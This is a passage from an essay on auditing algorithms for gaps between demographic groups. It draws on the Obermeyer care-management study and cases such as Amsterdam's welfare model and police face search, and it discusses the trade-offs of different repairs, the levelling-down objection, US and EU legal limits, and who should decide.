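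The best-known result from Obermeyer and colleagues' study is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measured illness by the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which a model can only predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But Obermeyer and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested that replacement by training three models in the same way and changing only what each one predicted.

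| The model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The patients it selected accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. Care management is partly meant to save money, so a hospital could defend predicting cost. But it would have to say openly that it was choosing patients for their expected cost, which is hard to reconcile with a program for people with complex health needs.

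Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company, unpaid, on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That reduction was measured on existing data, and the study describes releasing the new version only as a goal, so it is not evidence that any patient got better care. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". New York's financial and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

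Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run "a basic set of audits, a parity of predictions" before a product reaches patients. Parity in predicting cost would not have been enough for that algorithm. An internal team needs to compare the score with a second outcome that is closer to the system's purpose. For a hiring tool trained to imitate current employees, that outcome might be how well new recruits do the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, asks the same question about any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

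### Comparing the decisions

The remaining questions had very different answers in the five cases where an organisation had to act on a gap.

| System | Is the gap real? | Who bears the errors? | What is the alternative? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture detector | Uncertain, from six abnormal hips | Patients with missed fractures or needless scans | A radiologist reads the X-ray | Monitor false alarms in deformed hips |
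| Amsterdam's welfare model | Partly uncertain, and it reversed in the pilot | Applicants investigated without cause | Caseworkers with a bias of their own | Withdraw |
| Police face search | Yes, but its size in police use is unknown | People who resemble a suspect | A higher threshold and fewer leads | Raise the threshold, then lower it |
| Pymetrics's hiring models | Yes, in some positions | Rejected applicants | The employer's other ways of screening | Release if the ratio reaches 0.8 in testing |
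| Care-management score | Yes, confirmed by the developer | Sick patients who miss extra help | Doctors choose patients unaided | Test a new target |

The police had clearer evidence of bias than Amsterdam did, yet they went back to the lower threshold while Amsterdam gave up its model. The strength of the evidence therefore does not explain the decisions. The difference is partly reasonable, because Amsterdam's model had also failed to reduce investigations and the police stood to lose a tool that had solved cases. But the two organisations also placed the burden of proof differently. The city expected its model to be shown fair before it could continue, whereas the police kept using the software while no wrongful arrest was known.

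Unless an organisation measures the alternative, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers, it can reject a flawed system for something worse, or keep a flawed system because it assumes people would do no better.

Whether a gap matters depends on what happens after the system produces its output. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". An operator might catch a wrong face match by glancing at the photograph, or the match might bring officers to someone's door. This is a good reason to follow a sample of flagged people through to the end of the process. Error rates are still useful, since an organisation usually knows them long before it can trace what happened to everyone.

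### What each repair costs

Suppose a lung cancer screening program uses a model to screen 10,000 people from a larger group and 2,000 from a smaller one, and 5% of each group has the disease. The model finds 90% of the cancers in the larger group but 70% in the smaller one, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both. These numbers are made up, and the effects of moving the threshold assume that scores for healthy people and for people with cancer follow bell curves of the same width.

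| Change | Missed cancers, larger group | Missed cancers, smaller group | False alarms, larger group | False alarms, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 950 | 190 |
| Retrain until the model works equally well for both | 50 | 10 | 950 | 190 |
| Lower the threshold for everyone | 20 | 16 | 1,995 | 399 |
| Lower it for the smaller group only | 50 | 10 | 950 | 570 |
| Raise it for the larger group only | 150 | 30 | 197 | 190 |

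Successful retraining is the best outcome in the table because it helps the smaller group without making anyone else worse off. It is also the least certain, because developers need more examples of the cases the model gets wrong and may find few to collect. A retrained model needs a full new audit, because a change aimed at one group can affect others, as Amsterdam's reweighting affected parents.

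Lowering the threshold for everyone is quick and misses the fewest cancers, but it more than doubles the false alarms. It also leaves a gap of 12 percentage points in sensitivity, because the model is still worse at telling sick people from healthy ones in the smaller group.

A group-specific threshold closes the gap in sensitivity completely, but 30% of healthy people in the smaller group now get a false alarm, against 10% in the larger group. All the added false alarms fall on the group the change was meant to help. A separate threshold works much better when the model ranks people equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores, because it can then equalise the rates of both missed cases and false alarms. Before recommending a separate threshold, an auditor should therefore find out whether the model ranks people less accurately in one group or only gives that group lower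 scores.

Group-specific thresholds also require the system to have each person's group as an input when it makes a decision, and the categories can be crude. American laboratories used to adjust estimates of kidney function upwards for Black patients. The adjustment came from real data, but it treated everyone recorded as Black alike, and it could make them wait longer for a transplant. In 2021 a task force of two national kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

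The care-management study suggests that human review may correct very little of a subgroup gap. Of the patients who actually enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Review is more likely to help when the reviewer has information that the system lacks and sees cases that the system did not flag. It also takes staff time on every case, every year, whereas a successful repair to the model is a one-time expense.

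Restricting use protects a badly served group only if staff can identify its members beforehand and offer them an alternative that is at least as good. Withdrawing the system ends its benefits as well as its errors, so under the hospital audit method all parties should agree on a withdrawal level in advance.

### The levelling-down objection

The gap also closes in the last row of the cancer table, where sensitivity is 70% in both groups. But 100 more people in the larger group have their cancer missed, and no cancer patient in the smaller group is better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of problem the levelling-down objection. He pointed out that if equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one way, which seems absurd.

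Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods level down in practice. Most of these methods define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, with as little loss of overall accuracy as possible, so a method can succeed by making the better-served group, or even every group, worse off. A report that contained only the gap would not show this.

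One reply is that equality is only one of several values, so levelling down would be better in one respect but worse overall. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) describes this as the standard egalitarian reply and argues that it is inadequate. Even if the reply is sound, it gives an auditor little reason to accept the last row of the table, since most people would think that 100 missed cancers outweigh any gain from equal rates.

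Other egalitarians object to unequal treatment rather than unequal results. If a hospital tested its model carefully on one group and hardly at all on another, the neglected group has a fair complaint even before anyone counts the errors. But harming the first group does not answer that complaint. Jackson, Mississippi, closed public swimming pools in the 1960s instead of integrating them, and the US Supreme Court let the closures stand in 1971. Neither Black nor white residents could use the closed pools, but the insult to Black residents remained.

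The objection is weakest when one group's loss is another's gain. Places in a care-management program are limited, as jobs are, so selecting fewer White patients makes room for sicker Black patients. Even in the cancer example, raising the threshold spares 753 healthy people in the larger group a false alarm. For a welfare model, where wrongly flagging someone is the main harm, a higher threshold could be an improvement in itself. Whether a change levels down therefore depends on its effects on everyone, including people affected by errors that the chosen measure does not count.

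A temporary loss can also be worth accepting. If a hospital refuses to use a model until it works for both groups, the developer has a strong reason to fix it. Meanwhile, patients in the larger group go without a tool that would have helped them. Refusing is worth that risk if the developer is likely to fix the model within months, but not if nobody knows how to fix it.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell conclude that the field does not do the measurement needed to justify levelling down. They propose minimum rates that every group must reach, if necessary through group-specific thresholds. In the cancer example, a minimum sensitivity of 85% would require lowering the threshold for the smaller group only. The program would then miss 15 cancers in that group instead of 30 and raise about 419 false alarms, compared with 570 under full equality. A gap of five points would remain. A minimum seems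 a better default than equality because the only way to meet it is to improve someone's results. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, however, and a low one would allow a large gap.

### American legal limits

Measuring a gap is legally easier than correcting one. Title VII does not stop an employer from comparing its results by race or sex. Federal rules for lending are stricter and generally bar creditors from asking about race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages.

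A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A company therefore cannot correct a hiring test by giving Black applicants a lower pass mark, even if the test underestimates them. The amendment covers only employment, but a public body that set a separate threshold by race would have to meet the Constitution's strictest standard of review, which few racial classifications meet. Removing a requirement that is unrelated to the job is easier to defend legally, despite the Office of Legal Counsel's objections.

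Federal policy has moved further against using group results at all. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026, arguing that they effectively make companies decide by race. The Supreme Court has also agreed to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions. That case could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

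The EEOC has required larger employers to report their workers' race and sex since 1966. In December 2026 it voted 2–1 to end this requirement (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, had argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The vote doesn't ban employers from keeping these records, but some may stop collecting data they no longer have to submit. Their auditors would then be unable to compare results by race or sex.

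State law can instead give employers a reason to test for bias. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex obligations for employers there. The same audit may therefore help a national employer in a California court and create difficulties for it with the federal government.

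### European legal limits

In the European Union, an auditor's main difficulty has been getting the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so gaps by sex or age are easier to test for.

An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, widened the exception for bias testing. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as many hiring tools, use special-category data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions:

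- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and security is state of the art.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

A provider must meet all of these conditions, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The amendment also extends the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to providers of systems outside the high-risk category. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the wider exception as still limited to what is strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for that limit in January, according to the National Law Review. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

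Article 4a suits an auditor who needs ethnicity data for one round of testing. It is poorly suited to group-specific thresholds, because a system that applies them needs each person's ethnicity for as long as it runs, and the provider is supposed to delete the data. Equality law is a further obstacle. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically promoted women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. An automatic threshold that favours one sex looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*.

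European law has made it easier to test for bias, but the amendments also delayed the duties that would lead many organisations to do so. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

### How practitioners choose

Two interview studies suggest that teams often choose groups and measures for convenience. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267. Teams often learned of a problem from customer complaints or news coverage because nobody had thought to test the system on the affected group. Many teams had no demographic data about individual users. To fix a gap, they usually looked for more training data, while much fairness research had concentrated on new algorithms.

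For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) held interviews and workshops in which 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies planned tests of their own systems. The practitioners had trouble choosing performance measures and deciding which groups mattered most. They considered how severe the harm might be, but also how easy the data would be to collect, how bad a problem would look for the company, and what its customers or markets wanted. A group with little money and no public voice could easily rank last on these criteria, even if the system served it worst.

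Both interview studies cover technology companies before current language models became widespread, so hospitals and governments may choose differently. Pymetrics still fits the pattern, because it followed regulators on which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. Neither study gives a standard for how small a gap must be, and the cases suggest that organisations tend to take a figure from a regulator or decide after seeing the results.

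### Who should decide

Internal auditors should not make the final decision. Choosing between missed cancers and false alarms means judging whose interests come first, and expertise in statistics gives nobody special authority to do that. The Institute of Internal Auditors already separates the roles in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). A chief auditor who thinks that managers have accepted too much risk must raise it with them and, if they do not resolve it, take it to the board, but is not responsible for resolving the risk.

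The same standards treat auditors' objectivity as impaired if they audit work they were responsible for in the past year. That would rule out much of the hip fracture audit, where developers helped to examine their own detector. But the developers' knowledge of the model was too valuable to exclude. They could explain the errors while someone else chose the subgroups and wrote the conclusions.

Being able to report to the board protects an auditor from an engineering manager who wants to launch a system. It offers much less protection when the whole organisation benefits from the system, as a police force does from more leads. The board then has the same interest as the manager, and the people harmed by the system's errors are outside the organisation.

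MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends bringing affected communities and domain experts into nontechnical discussions of who could be harmed and how. Ragnedda and Ruiu go further and want affected people to influence a system's objective before deployment. Their proposed audit would record who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They note that the EU's assessments of effects on fundamental rights encourage such participation only "where appropriate".

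The organisation still has to make a decision after consulting the people affected, because they may disagree. For example, people whose photographs are in a police database may want a different threshold from victims of violent crime. Those consulted may also have no power over the outcome. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council advised the city to stop more than a year before the pilot began. At a minimum, the organisation should publish the advice it received and give reasons for rejecting it. For high-stakes public systems, a regulator or elected body should also see the test results before the organisation decides, so that it has a chance to object.

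### Fixing the rule before the results

Whoever decides what to do about a subgroup gap should write down the decision rule before seeing the results. A written rule, like a fixed pass mark for hiring tools, stops an organisation from picking the most flattering measure afterwards. It also helps an honest team, because people who have worked on a system for a year tend to see the same gap as less serious.

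The rule should specify the largest acceptable gap and what to do when results are inconclusive. The retrained smile detector from the photo booth example found 90% of smiles in the smaller group and 96% in the larger one. If the auditors had tested it on 50 smiles from the smaller group and 500 from the larger, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −2.5 to 14.5 percentage points. With 500 smiles from each group, it would run from 2.9 to 9.1. The rule could accept the detector if the whole interval is below the limit, as suggested for the face searches, and reject it if the whole interval is above.

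| Largest acceptable gap | Result with 50 smiles from the smaller group | Result with 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Inconclusive | Reject |
| 5 points | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 10 points | Inconclusive | Accept |

More data settles two of the three cases, but in opposite directions, so the choice of limit matters as much as the measurement. One way to choose a limit is to work out how many people the gap affects. For a photo booth, a six-point gap means six more missed photographs for every 100 smiles, and a limit of ten points might be tolerable. In the cancer program, the same gap would mean six more missed cancers among the 100 people in the smaller group who have the disease. A hospital would need a very good reason to accept that if a fix were available.

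The organisation should choose in advance what it will do by default if a result is inconclusive, because otherwise the decision usually goes to whoever benefits from delay. A hospital might have a radiologist read every scan from the smaller group while it collects more cases. For a welfare model that is not yet in use, the obvious default is to wait before deploying it.

The main objection to fixed rules is that the people who write them cannot anticipate everything. Nobody had planned to compare abnormal hips before a radiologist looked at the detector's errors. A rule can deal with such discoveries by requiring a new sample to confirm them, with the same limit as for the planned groups. A rule can also be wrong, because it uses the wrong measure or blocks a system that would save lives. The organisation should then be able to depart from it, provided that a named person signs a dated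 explanation of what changed and what evidence would reverse the decision. Under this requirement, the police chiefs who restored the lower threshold would have had to explain why a fall in possible matches, without a count of correct ones, was enough to justify the change.
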